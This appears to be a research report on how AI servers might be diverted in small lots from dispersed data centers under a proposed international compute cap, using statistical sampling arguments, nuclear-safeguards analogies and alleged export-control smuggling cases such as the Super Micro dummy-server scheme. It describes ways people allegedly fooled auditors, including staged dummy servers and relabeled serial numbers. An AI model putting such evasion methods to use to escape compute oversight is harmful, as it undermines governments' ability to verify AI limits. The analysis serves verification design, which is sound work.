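# Small-lot diversion of AI chips from dispersed sites: what export-control smuggling cases show

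## What small-lot diversion is and why the number of sites might matter

Small-lot diversion is the transfer of AI servers, a few at a time, from their declared owner, place or use to an undeclared one, so that each loss is easy to overlook or explain away. It comes up in debates about international agreements on AI, where some researchers want governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI systems. A cap would leave millions of existing chips in the world, and the parties would have to choose between keeping them in a few large data centers open to inspection or in many small ones. One objection to using many small sites is that each extra site gives someone another chance to remove a few machines unnoticed.

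Nobody can test that objection directly, because no compute cap exists. But the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China since October 2022, and traders have kept getting the chips there through intermediary countries. Most of the known cases are still allegations, but they are the best available record of how AI chips leave their documented locations.

### Chips, servers and racks

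An AI chip is a processor designed to do the enormous numbers of parallel multiplications and additions that make up most of machine learning. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, which Nvidia, the dominant seller, released in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. It puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 a chip.

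An AI server is a metal chassis that usually holds eight AI chips, along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and network ports. The chips in one H100 server cost about $250,000. Nvidia's own version, the DGX H100, weighs around 130 kilograms, so two people with a pallet jack can load it into a van. Three of these servers make a modest load and contain about $750,000 worth of chips.

Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack-scale system, a full cabinet of 72 chips sold as one machine. At least one 72-chip rack has reached China despite its weight. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once remarked that the company's Grace Blackwell platform weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports this alongside his claim that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned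 Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed in November 2026 that a rack found in a Shanghai data center was a sample unit it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers and said it had held the required permits. It had asked the customer, whom it did not name, for an explanation, so it was still unclear how the rack got to Shanghai.

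That rack holds as many chips as nine ordinary eight-chip servers, and removing it would leave a visible gap on the floor. Small-lot diversion in the strict sense mostly involves those servers.

### What a compute cap would limit

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The draft treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of late 2024, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. To make those limits enforceable, it also requires any set of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

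Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly by asking what a violator could do with that many chips. At half utilization and 8-bit precision, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, one stolen eight-chip server would need about four years to complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP, ten servers would need about five months, and a hundred would need two weeks. These estimates generously assume that larger groups of servers work together as efficiently as two do. A single small lot is therefore close to harmless under this cap, and the concern is repeated diversion or several diverters pooling their chips.

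These figures also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year, which is why their treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware. If such restrictions failed, ten stolen servers would provide the same AI capability as thirty a year earlier.

### Dispersal and consolidation

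One argument for dispersing chips is that it makes it harder for a host government to seize a large working cluster. The government can expel inspectors whenever it likes, and if the site holds 100,000 chips, it then has a cluster with the power, cooling and cabling already in place. If the same chips are split evenly among a dozen countries, a host that seizes its share gets about 8,300. If all the small sites are in one country, the host can seize every one, but it has to move the servers to one site and connect them before it has a large cluster again.

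That delay has some value. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity, and lists its length under various conditions as an open research question. In the game-theoretic model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time available to respond to a breakout shrinks during a pause because installed computing capacity keeps growing, even though the visible gap between the leader's and the follower's AI systems stays the same. If that is right, a few weeks of trucking and rewiring would give the other parties a few weeks to react.

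The number of weeks is uncertain and may be lower than it would be if the servers had to be moved in convoys. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many separate data centers train one model together over a network. They mention sites of around 5,000 chips that could jointly carry out a large training run. A host that seized twenty such sites might then leave the servers where they were. Scher and Thiergart suggest a hard limit on how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, but this would help only if the limit still worked after the seizure.

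Consolidation has a more obvious appeal because it leaves fewer places to watch. The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to find its clusters above the threshold and bring them into declared facilities. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to count, and so is a single NVL72 rack. Chips count together if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between chassis. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues argue that consolidated chips are easier to monitor and, if a country breaks the agreement, easier to disable. Their draft also bars parties from spreading chips over so many locations that monitoring all of them becomes infeasible,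 and lets the treaty's technical body order further consolidation.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only one, the draft treaty, includes consolidation into monitored facilities. The others rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, chip registries or controls built into the chip, though omitting consolidation doesn't imply opposition to it. The paper itself adopts consolidation as its baseline because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Scher and Thiergart also write that centralizing AI computing makes verification easier, but because fewer governments then have to take part. That reason supports involving fewer countries but doesn't settle how many buildings each country should have.

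One hybrid proposal, mentioned in *5 Plan A Scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would centralize computing in particular countries outside the agreement, under military watch. This would avoid an untrustworthy host by choosing a different one. The post's own first alternative would track and control each chip, wherever it is, through monitoring hardware and a remote kill switch. Scher and colleagues would accept something like that in time, but they expect secure on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. They think today's chips can be monitored only by gathering them where inspectors can reach them, and that the only alternative is to destroy them.

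### The objection to many sites

If 100,000 chips, or 12,500 eight-chip servers, are in one facility, they have one perimeter, one roster of guards and technicians, and one stream of deliveries and repairs. If they are spread over a hundred facilities of 125 servers each, there are a hundred perimeters, rosters and streams to monitor. A thief or a corrupt manager needs only one site with a bribable night guard or a sloppy repair log, whereas the inspectorate has to keep all hundred up to standard, probably without a hundred times the staff. Some equipment costs also increase with the number of sites. Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that governments could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years, with a scheme that requires special verification hardware in the data centers.

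Repairs are a particular concern because they provide a legitimate reason to take a server off-site. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and it requires 14 days' notice and approval before any chip is moved. These rules would apply at every site, so each additional site is another place where someone could apply them badly.

Three considerations weaken the case for consolidating chips at fewer sites. An inspector can count all the servers in a room of 125 in one visit, and three missing machines are more conspicuous there than in a hall of 12,500. Consolidation also requires moving chips to the larger facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten name transport as a point where an actor could acquire chips outside an agreement. Finally, a government that wants a hidden cluster may have better sources of chips than supervised sites. Koopmanschap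 and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. After subtracting the chips attributed to China and to smaller known firms, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner, and a government might fail to declare some of those.

Diverted chips would be hard to find afterwards, wherever they came from. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think it is unclear how hard clusters of 1,000 chips would be to find, and that clusters below 100 may be quite hard. A site that received ten stolen servers would have fewer than 100 chips, so detection would depend mostly on noticing the loss at the site they were taken from.

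How much the number of sites matters depends on where diversion happens. It matters a great deal if chips mostly disappear from working data centers, through back doors and fake repairs. If they mostly disappear earlier, because the buyer was a front from the start or the shipment never reached its stated address, splitting the installed stock over more buildings adds less risk than the objection implies.

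### The export rules that created the record

Export controls pose a problem similar to the one a cap would. In both cases, a government wants to know where valuable chips are, relies on their owners' declarations, and sends officials to check a few of them, while someone stands to profit from a false declaration.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued its first broad controls on advanced chips for China on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision covered chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just under the first limits. It also extended license requirements to countries including Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing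 Equipment* explains that the bureau did this because it had seen Chinese entities using third countries to divert restricted goods. From November 2023 the bureau also required licenses for sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere abroad, and Quartz (2026) reported that it issued guidance clarifying this requirement in May 2026.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license even for the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Policy then loosened. In January 2026 the bureau began case-by-case review of applications to sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*). HeadTopics reported that licensing data released by a US House committee covers nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips approved for Chinese companies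 between December 2025 and May 2026. A chip that was contraband in a 2024 case can therefore be eligible for a license two years later.

Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore needed no license. The Biden administration issued a worldwide license requirement in January 2025, but it never took effect. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licenses to export the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* quotes the department's reason, a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and notes that officials will consider each country's export controls when they review applications. The rule took effect on November 19 and exempts certain US-related buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

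One clause of that rule already covers dispersed sites. It requires a license for chips bound for data centers that supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. One H100 has 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. The rule counts separate sites together if they operate over a network as one pool, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting that pool among buildings.

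In the earlier period, a sale to an ordinary Malaysian buyer could be lawful, and the offense was re-exporting the chips or making a false statement about the re-export. The Rakyat Post reported that Malaysia had no specific law against re-exporting them.

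## When a count of servers would reveal a small loss

Under a compute cap, inspectors could repeatedly visit the same buildings with a list of the machines that should be there. Scher and colleagues propose that each government submit a list of the location, type and serial number of the chips in its declared clusters, and update it at least every 90 days. How small a loss inspectors would notice depends on how many servers they check, how they choose them and how many missing servers they excuse. The number of buildings matters mainly because it affects those choices.

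This section uses the earlier hypothetical example of 12,500 eight-chip servers, held either at one site or at 100 sites of 125 each, and assumes that every chip is an H100. The calculations are rough and original to this report, except where the text names a source.

### How many missing servers matter

In real training runs, an H100 runs below its peak of 10^15 operations per second, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, one chip completes about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so 325 chips, or 41 servers, reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. That is 0.3% of the total stock, or a third of one small site.

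A run of 10^26 operations needs a hundred times as much hardware, about 32,500 chips, or nearly a third of the stock. Someone taking ten servers a week would need almost eight years to collect that many chips. Small-lot diversion therefore threatens a low cap much more than a high one.

The 41-server figure could easily be too high. With Scher and colleagues' assumptions of half utilization and faster 8-bit arithmetic, 17 servers are enough. A diverter who can wait a year needs only about ten, even at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying limits on AI training by inspecting chips, Shavit (2023) similarly calculates that 82 H100s, or about ten servers, running perfectly for a year could repeat the training of PaLM, a Google language model that took 2.56 × 10^24 operations. All these estimates assume that the diverter can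 wire the stolen servers into one cluster and power and cool it.

### Sampling from the register

Inspectors can check a sample instead of all 12,500 servers by drawing serial numbers at random from the register and looking for each machine at its listed location. They have to draw from the register because a sample of the machines on the floor can't include a stolen server. Shavit describes the same check for single chips, in which a matching serial number confirms that the inspector has the right chip and that the owner hasn't secretly resold it.

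If the register lists N servers and d of them are missing, each draw has a d/N chance of picking a missing one. The chance that n draws pick at least one is:

detection = 1 − (1 − d/N)^n

If 125 servers are missing, or 1% of the stock, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing server. If 41 are missing, the chance falls to 63%, and inspectors need to sample about 900 to get back to 95%. The sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly three times the stock divided by the number missing.

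The formula slightly understates the inspectors' chances because it allows them to draw the same server twice. An exact calculation reduces the sample for 41 missing servers from 912 to about 880. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) makes a similar comparison for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The agency's approximation is closer than this formula, and the exact method never saves more than three samples in the cases that matter for its inspections.

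The number of sites doesn't appear in the formula. If inspectors draw 300 serial numbers from one list covering all 100 sites, they have the same chance of picking a missing server whether the 41 missing servers came from one room or 41 different rooms. Shavit applies the same logic to several owners who each lend a few chips to a shared illegal training run. He suggests that an international inspectorate treat them as one owner and sample their combined stock, though this takes many more samples than auditing one firm.

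Dispersal makes inspectors travel more. A random draw of 300 serial numbers would send them to about 95 of the 100 sites, to look at roughly three servers in each. Once there, it makes sense for an inspector to count the whole room. At two minutes per server, the 125 servers at a site take about four hours. Counting all 12,500 takes around 420 hours wherever they are, so dispersal adds only travel, with 100 trips per round of inspections instead of one.

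That workload looks manageable. Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, including the records of what each chip has computed, and estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch ten million chips worldwide for training runs of around 10^25 operations. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Confirming that a server is present takes much less work than reading a chip's records. Even at Shavit's pace, checking 912 servers every quarter would occupy about four inspectors, plus their travel time.

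### When the number of sites changes the result

Dispersal makes a loss harder to detect if inspectors visit only some of the sites to reduce travel. Suppose they choose ten of the 100 sites at random and count every server there. They check 1,250 servers, more than the 912 that would give them a 95% chance of detecting the loss if sampled from the whole register. But if a thief took all 41 missing servers from one site, the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of visiting it, and the chance would be the same if the thief had emptied the site. If the thief took one server from each of 41 sites, the inspectors would almost certainly find at least one gap.

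Inspectors who visit every site might excuse a shortfall of up to two servers at each, assuming that somebody mislabeled them or sent them for repair. That tolerance would hide at most two missing servers at a single site, but it could hide 200 across 100 sites, enough to complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 18 days.

The table shows the chance that inspectors notice 41 missing servers in the dispersed version of the example.

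| Inspection plan | All 41 from one site | One from each of 41 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Check 300 servers drawn from the whole register | 63% | 63% |
| Check 912 servers drawn from the whole register | 95% | 95% |
| Count every server at ten random sites, excuse nothing | 10% | over 99% |
| Count every server at all 100 sites, excuse two per site | 100% | 0% |

A diverter who knows which plan the inspectors use can choose the column that suits him. The random draw from the whole register is the only plan here under which no column is better for him than another. Inspectors could also alternate between plans without announcing which comes next. Shavit notes that the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret. All four plans assume that inspectors can tell a working server from a dummy, which they allegedly failed to do in the Super Micro case.

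The comparison between 200 hidden servers and two is unfair to small sites, because a bigger site makes more honest mistakes and should have a larger tolerance. A tolerance of 1.6% would hide 200 servers in either version of the example. Suppose honest errors leave one unexplained gap for every 250 servers. A small site then averages half a gap and exceeds two by chance in about 1.4% of counts, so a limit of two is reasonable there. The large site averages 50 gaps, so a limit of two would raise a false alarm at almost every count. Inspectors would have to set the limit at about 67 to keep false alarms to one count in a hundred.

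On those assumptions, inspectors who judge each site separately could miss 200 servers at the small sites and 67 at the large one. They could remove the difference by also adding up the shortfalls from all 100 sites and applying the limit of 67 to the total, because random errors at different sites partly cancel out. But a diverter who knew the limit and prevented all honest errors could still take 67 servers, more than the 41 needed for a prohibited run. Under a cap of 10^24, a purely statistical allowance is too loose for either arrangement, and inspectors would need to ask about individual machines.

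### Counting items and measuring bulk material

This kind of sampling comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether civilian nuclear material has gone into weapons. Krieger and Burr explain that the IAEA bases its sample sizes on the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might require. Statisticians call the method attribute sampling because each item either passes or fails. Here, the 41 servers are the equivalent of a significant quantity. Inspectors decide what loss would matter, then calculate how many items they must check.

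The IAEA's sampling plans assume that all items in a group contained the same mass of nuclear material before any diversion, according to *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017). A register of identical H100 servers would fit that assumption, but a real stock would mix several generations of chips and include 72-chip racks. Inspectors would have to sort the machines by computing power and check a larger share of the more powerful ones.

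Servers are much easier to account for than the powders and liquids in a nuclear fuel plant. If a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, a loss of 8 kilograms could be theft or measurement error. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the difference between the recorded and measured amounts material unaccounted for (MUF), and notes that the agency evaluates MUF statistically only at plants that handle material in bulk. A count of servers has no such measurement error. If the register lists 125 servers and the room contains 124, inspectors can identify the missing one by its serial number and ask where it went.

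The glossary distinguishes two ways of hiding a diversion, and both could be used in a data center. In "diversion into MUF", an operator removes material and adjusts the accounts to show the loss, hoping that inspectors will attribute it to measurement uncertainty. An operator allowed a generous tolerance for missing servers could do much the same. In "diversion into D", the operator removes material and leaves the accounts unchanged, so inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring the containers. A data center operator could likewise leave a stolen server on the register, but a random check would find it missing.

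Operators can also abuse legitimate entries in the accounts. The IAEA warns that a diverter can use unverified entries for discarded material, transfers to waste and nuclear losses to make the unaccounted amount any figure they want. In a data center, the corresponding entries are repairs, scrapped machines and losses in transit. Shavit proposes an international directory that would record changes such as resale and damage, and an investigation if one owner reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. Someone diverting small lots would keep each report below the threshold for an investigation, so inspectors would also need to check some of the small claims.

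Nuclear inspectors distinguish between abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts over a long period. In an abrupt diversion, the thief tries to finish before the next inspection. If he takes 41 servers the day after a quarterly inspection, he has 90 days to finish a run of 10^24 operations. The next sample of 300 servers has a 63% chance of revealing the theft, but the run would be over by then. Monthly samples of the same size would give inspectors three checks in that time and a 95% chance of discovering the theft by the third. A full count every quarter would certainly reveal the loss, but perhaps too late to stop the run.

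Protracted diversion is hard to detect in a bulk plant because each small loss can stay within the measurement error. Stealing servers gradually gives inspectors more chances to detect the theft, because a stolen machine is still missing at the next inspection. If the thief takes the 41 servers over a year, about ten per quarter, and inspectors sample 300 servers at the end of each quarter, the chance of finding a gap rises from 21% at the first inspection to 63% at the fourth. The chance of finding at least one gap during the year is 91%.

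That advantage disappears if inspectors delete missing servers they have excused from the register. A tolerance of two missing servers per site, renewed every quarter, would allow 800 servers a year to leave the 100 sites. An excused server therefore has to stay on the register until it returns, as a broken chip does under the draft treaty until officials certify its destruction.

Even a perfect count of servers covers only declared machines, so it would miss chips that never entered the register. Nuclear verification has had a similar problem. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. The most notable failures came from an earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

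### How many servers are away for repair

Inspectors should base any allowance for repairs on how often technicians replace chips and how long a server is away. Reliability research often measures errors and interrupted computing jobs instead. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a peak mean time between failures of 56.6 hours for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs, the type of processor that includes the H100. That is about 155 failures a year, or one for every 19 chips. It also cites a training run by Meta on 992 older A100 chips that needed more than 105 restarts, one every 14 hours, which is twelve times the first cluster's rate per chip. A restart can follow a software or network fault that requires no new hardware, so neither figure is a replacement rate.

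The lower figure, one failure per 19 chips per year, still gives a rough idea of the scale. At that rate, the 100,000 chips in the example would have about 100 failures a week. If every failure sent a whole server away for two weeks, about 200 servers would be absent at any time. That is 1.6% of the stock, the same as two per small site, but the repair assumption is extreme. If only one failure in ten required the server to leave, about 20 would be absent in total, and a tolerance of two per site would be ten times too high. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and an inspectorate would want operators' repair records before it set a limit.

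Newer chips may also fail more often than older ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that the average time between memory errors is 3.2 times shorter for an H100 than for an A100. An inspectorate that based its tolerance on A100 records might set it too low for H100s and flag many legitimate repairs.

Data centers can also lose a server without any customer noticing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyzed two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a large system with A40, A100 and H100 chips. It projects that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to handle GPU failures. That would be roughly 6 to 25 spare servers at a site of 125, and 625 to 2,500 at a site of 12,500. Stealing a few spares wouldn't interrupt anyone's work, so inspectors couldn't rely on user complaints and would have to count idle machines too.

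If only about 20 servers are away at once, inspectors could investigate every absence instead of accepting some number of missing servers as presumed repairs. For each server, they could ask for the repair company's receipt, confirm the serial number with that company and set a return date. Checking 20 absences would take nearly the same work whether the servers came from one site or a hundred, if the small sites kept equally good repair logs. Seals and location checks could reduce the work further by showing when a server moved.

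### The odds of a corrupt manager

The argument that more sites mean more thieves is strongest when each site's manager has an independent chance of being corrupt. If that chance is 1%, 100 sites have a 63% chance of having at least one corrupt manager. The expected number of servers under corrupt control is 125 whether the servers are consolidated or dispersed. With all 12,500 servers at one site, there is a 1% chance that all of them are exposed. With 125 servers at each of 100 sites, an average of one site has a corrupt manager.

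Which is worse depends on the cap. One small site holds three times the 41 servers needed for a run of 10^24 operations, so under a low cap the 63% chance is what matters, and consolidation looks much safer. A run of 10^26 would take the entire stock of 33 small sites. The chance that 33 of the 100 independent managers are corrupt is effectively zero, but the manager of the single large site would still control enough chips. He would have to remove a third of them unnoticed, though, and would probably need his government's help to do it.

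The ratio of 63 to 1 also depends on counting managers rather than everyone who could take a server. Suppose the large site has 20 employees with the necessary access, each small site has two, and each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance of at least one corrupt employee is then 18% at the large site and 87% across the small ones. Dispersal still increases the risk, but by a factor of about five. Nobody knows the rate of corruption at supervised data centers, since none exist, so these figures illustrate the comparison but can't predict how often thefts would occur.

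Even a corrupt manager acting alone can hide the theft of only two servers if inspectors count every server and allow two gaps per site. A diverter who wanted 41 servers would need cooperation at 21 sites, which is extremely unlikely if the managers are independent. The 200-server loophole is therefore mainly useful to someone who controls most of the sites, such as a company that runs them all or the host government. Such a diverter could also give orders to the manager of a single large site, so consolidating the sites would remove the loophole only if inspectors allowed fewer gaps in total.

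## The Super Micro case: whole consignments diverted and dummy servers shown to inspectors

Random sampling and full counts work only if inspectors can recognize a real server. US prosecutors allege that auditors in Southeast Asia failed to do so in August 2025, when they recorded 2,107 AI servers after the people who met them had set out non-working copies. Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, had made and sold the real servers, which had allegedly already gone to China.

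Prosecutors charged three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. The details of the scheme below are allegations unless stated otherwise.

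### The route through Taiwan and Southeast Asia

Prosecutors describe the route in the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 19, 2026). Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a license to send them there.

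Super Micro's compliance staff had to approve each allocation of servers, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave the staff false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. If so, Company-1 was a shell buyer, a company that orders chips in its own name to pass them to a hidden end user.

Prosecutors haven't named Company-1. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was among the end customers. According to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, Alibaba said it has no business ties with Super Micro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. OBON's chief executive denied involvement in smuggling, according to HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling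 Super Micro Servers to China*. In May 2024, OBON had announced plans to deploy Super Micro servers for a Thai cloud company, Siam AI Cloud, which later became an official Nvidia partner. If Bloomberg is right about the name, an auditor who looked up the buyer would have found a public reason for it to want AI servers.

### How much went to China

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department quantifies the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. For the rest of the period, its release refers only to "massive quantities." Even so, news stories often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

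Purchases seem to have grown quickly. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* cites the indictment for $99.7 million of sales to the intermediary in one fiscal quarter of 2024. About a year later, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in three weeks. Gerut (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, that Company-1 became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers. Super Micro's revenue was about $22 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, or roughly $1.3 billion in an average three weeks. The $510 million was about 40% of that, so the orders can't have been hard to notice inside the company.

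Prosecutors haven't published the number of servers they think reached China. At $250,000 per server, the price of the chips in an H100 machine, $510 million would buy about 2,000 servers and $2.5 billion about 10,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because some of the servers contained B200s, a newer and more expensive chip. An FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" in the Justice Department's release, but to "significant quantities" in the version published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

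Even the low end of that range is far more than small-lot diversion would yield. Two thousand H100 servers contain about 16,000 chips. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in under two days and one of 10^26 in about six months. A thief taking ten servers a week from data centers would need about four years to collect 2,000.

### Holds, leases and a "friendly" auditor

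According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff placed holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits, arranged for an auditor whom the indictment describes as "friendly", and helped produce false lease agreements that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

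If the indictment is accurate, someone in compliance was worried enough to put shipments on hold, and more senior people, who stood to gain from the sales, overruled them. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, described a somewhat different failure, saying that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme.

Press reports had raised the same worry well before the large shipments of spring 2025. The City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System, a Florida pension fund, cites several of them in its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), which accuses Super Micro of misleading investors. According to the complaint, Reuters reported in April 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro and others. That December, Reuters and The Information reported that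 Nvidia had asked its biggest distributors, including Super Micro, to make spot checks in Southeast Asia to make sure customers there hadn't passed their servers on to China. Nvidia made the request after the Commerce Department asked it how its chips were reaching China.

After Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024, a board member also reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around the controls, according to *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest* (Gerut, 2026). The alleged scheme was under way at the time. The company hasn't disclosed whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1. A review of paperwork would probably have cleared sales to Company-1 anyway, since the defendants were allegedly forging the paperwork.

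### The audit of August 2025

In August 2025, three months after the $510 million of shipments, Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1's purchases at the places where it was supposedly storing them, including a rented warehouse. The defendants had allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of Super Micro's products. Gerut reports that they organized a team in Southeast Asia for the job and arranged its meals and vans. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) gives the compliance team's recorded count as 2,107.

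At least one auditor may not have seen even the dummy servers in person. KION, a California television station, reports an allegation that an auditor was off-site, enjoying entertainment the intermediary had paid for, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the dummies.

The count could establish that about 2,100 objects resembling Super Micro servers were in the right place, but not that they contained Nvidia chips. An auditor could have checked for the chips by opening a few boxes, switching the machines on and reading the chips' identity from the hardware.

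The deception was so large that a few hardware tests would have exposed it. If every machine in the warehouse was a dummy, the first test would have revealed one. If half were real, five random tests would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy. A few dummies covering a small loss are much harder to find. At a site with 125 servers, three of them dummies, ten random tests would find at least one dummy only 22% of the time, and inspectors would have to test 79 machines for a 95% chance.

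A dummy server would be easier to detect in a working data center, where a real server draws power, gives off heat and answers on the network. The operator's monitoring software would show that the real server was missing, unless the operator was in on the theft or the server was an idle spare. Company-1's servers were supposedly in storage, where nobody expects them to be running. Storing them should itself have raised suspicion, because AI servers lose value as newer chips come out, and a company that had really paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them would want to use them.

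It is also unclear what total the auditors compared their count with. At $250,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth about $527 million, close to the value of the spring shipments, though this may be a coincidence. At that price, Company-1 would have bought roughly 10,000 servers over the two years. To check whether the company still had them, an auditor would have had to add up every delivery and ask to see every server, at whatever locations the company claimed.

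### The official check of December 2025

The second inspection was a post-shipment verification by the US Commerce Department, a type of end-use check in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the party listed in the paperwork. It covered Company-1's purchases from Super Micro. Some of the dummy servers from August allegedly reappeared at a warehouse that Company-1 was renting.

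According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unboxing dummy servers, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the machines in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer.

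It is uncertain whether the dummy servers worked a second time. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, wrote that they had fooled the department. The Justice Department more cautiously describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection. A grand jury indicted the three men about three months later, so officials may already have had doubts when they arrived. The August audit is therefore better evidence that a count can miss diversion.

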